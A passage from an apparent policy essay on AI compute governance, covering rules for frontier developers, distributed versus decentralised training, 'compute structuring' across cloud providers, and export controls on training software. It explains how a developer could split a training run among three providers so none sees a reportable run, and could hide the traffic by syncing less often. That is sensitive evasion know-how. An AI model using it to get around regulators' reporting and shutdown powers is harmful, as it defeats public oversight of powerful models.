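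One advantage of rules for frontier developers is that they apply to a small number of identifiable companies. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can't rely on regulating only how people use models, because someone could steal a model and run copies on few chips, and some harms could begin inside the company that trained it. Duties that apply during training would catch problems earlier, but they would not constrain a foreign developer that ignores them or a smaller one below the threshold. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks too.

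### Training across many sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a model across several sites. In "distributed" training, one organisation coordinates data centres that may be far apart. In "decentralised" training, a community contributes the computing and no central body is in charge. The software is similar, but distributed training mostly helps large companies get round electricity shortages, while decentralised training could leave a regulator with nobody to hold responsible.

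Both make it easier to hide a large run by splitting it up, which the paper calls "compute structuring". Suppose a developer wants to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If it divides the work equally among three cloud companies, each sees fewer than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and none has reason to report a run above the threshold. The law still applies to the finished model, but a regulator may not know that the model exists.

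Cloud companies might notice the parts exchanging data if they shared records of traffic and internet addresses. A developer could make this harder by exchanging updates even less often than INTELLECT-1's sites did. Kryś and colleagues thought customer checks and monitoring were developing too slowly to deal with the problem, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try it. The November rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and operate as a unified whole, but it is unclear whether that would cover sites with different owners that exchange updates every hour.

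Shutting down a dangerous model could also become harder. A government can order one data centre to stop, and even a model with public weights needs specialised machines to run at scale. But a government would have no single place to intervene in a network whose participants deal directly with each other and replace any that drop out. No training project had reached that point when the paper appeared in 2025. Covenant-72B later came closer, but its organisers still chose the method and the software, and its compute was about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

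The paper does not conclude that chip controls are obsolete, because a developer still needs as many chips when they are spread across sites. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory speed and on the equipment that connects chips inside a server, since these remain important when the links between sites are slow. They take no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad overall. It could spread power more widely and let people train on private data without handing it over, and they think governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the frontier.

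### The case for withholding some software

If chips are scarce, a rival with poor software gets less computation from each one. Doubling utilisation adds as much computing power as doubling the number of chips, so a government that restricts chips has some reason to object when its own companies publish code that uses chips more efficiently. Even delaying rivals would give defenders more time.

At the rate of progress Gundlach and colleagues assume, withholding software that halves the computing needed for training would delay a rival by about eight months, and only if the rival could not write similar software. Leading Chinese companies clearly can, since ByteDance, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all published training software that people elsewhere now use. If both countries stopped sharing, American developers would therefore lose something too. Withholding would most slow groups with chips but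 few engineers, including universities and smaller allied countries. The case for secrecy would be stronger for an unpublished method that cut the computing needed by a factor of ten or more, at least until others found it.

Restrictions would also be burdensome to enforce. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. The same would be true of frameworks, whose developers would have to know who downloaded each copy. Sastry and colleagues worry that rules against sharing information mainly hold back people who obey the law. Start-ups and academics would lose more than the frontier labs, which already have private frameworks.

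Users could also move to foreign software. Another Just Security article predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. Frameworks are easier to replace than models, because a team can often keep its data and move its weights to another framework with a conversion program.
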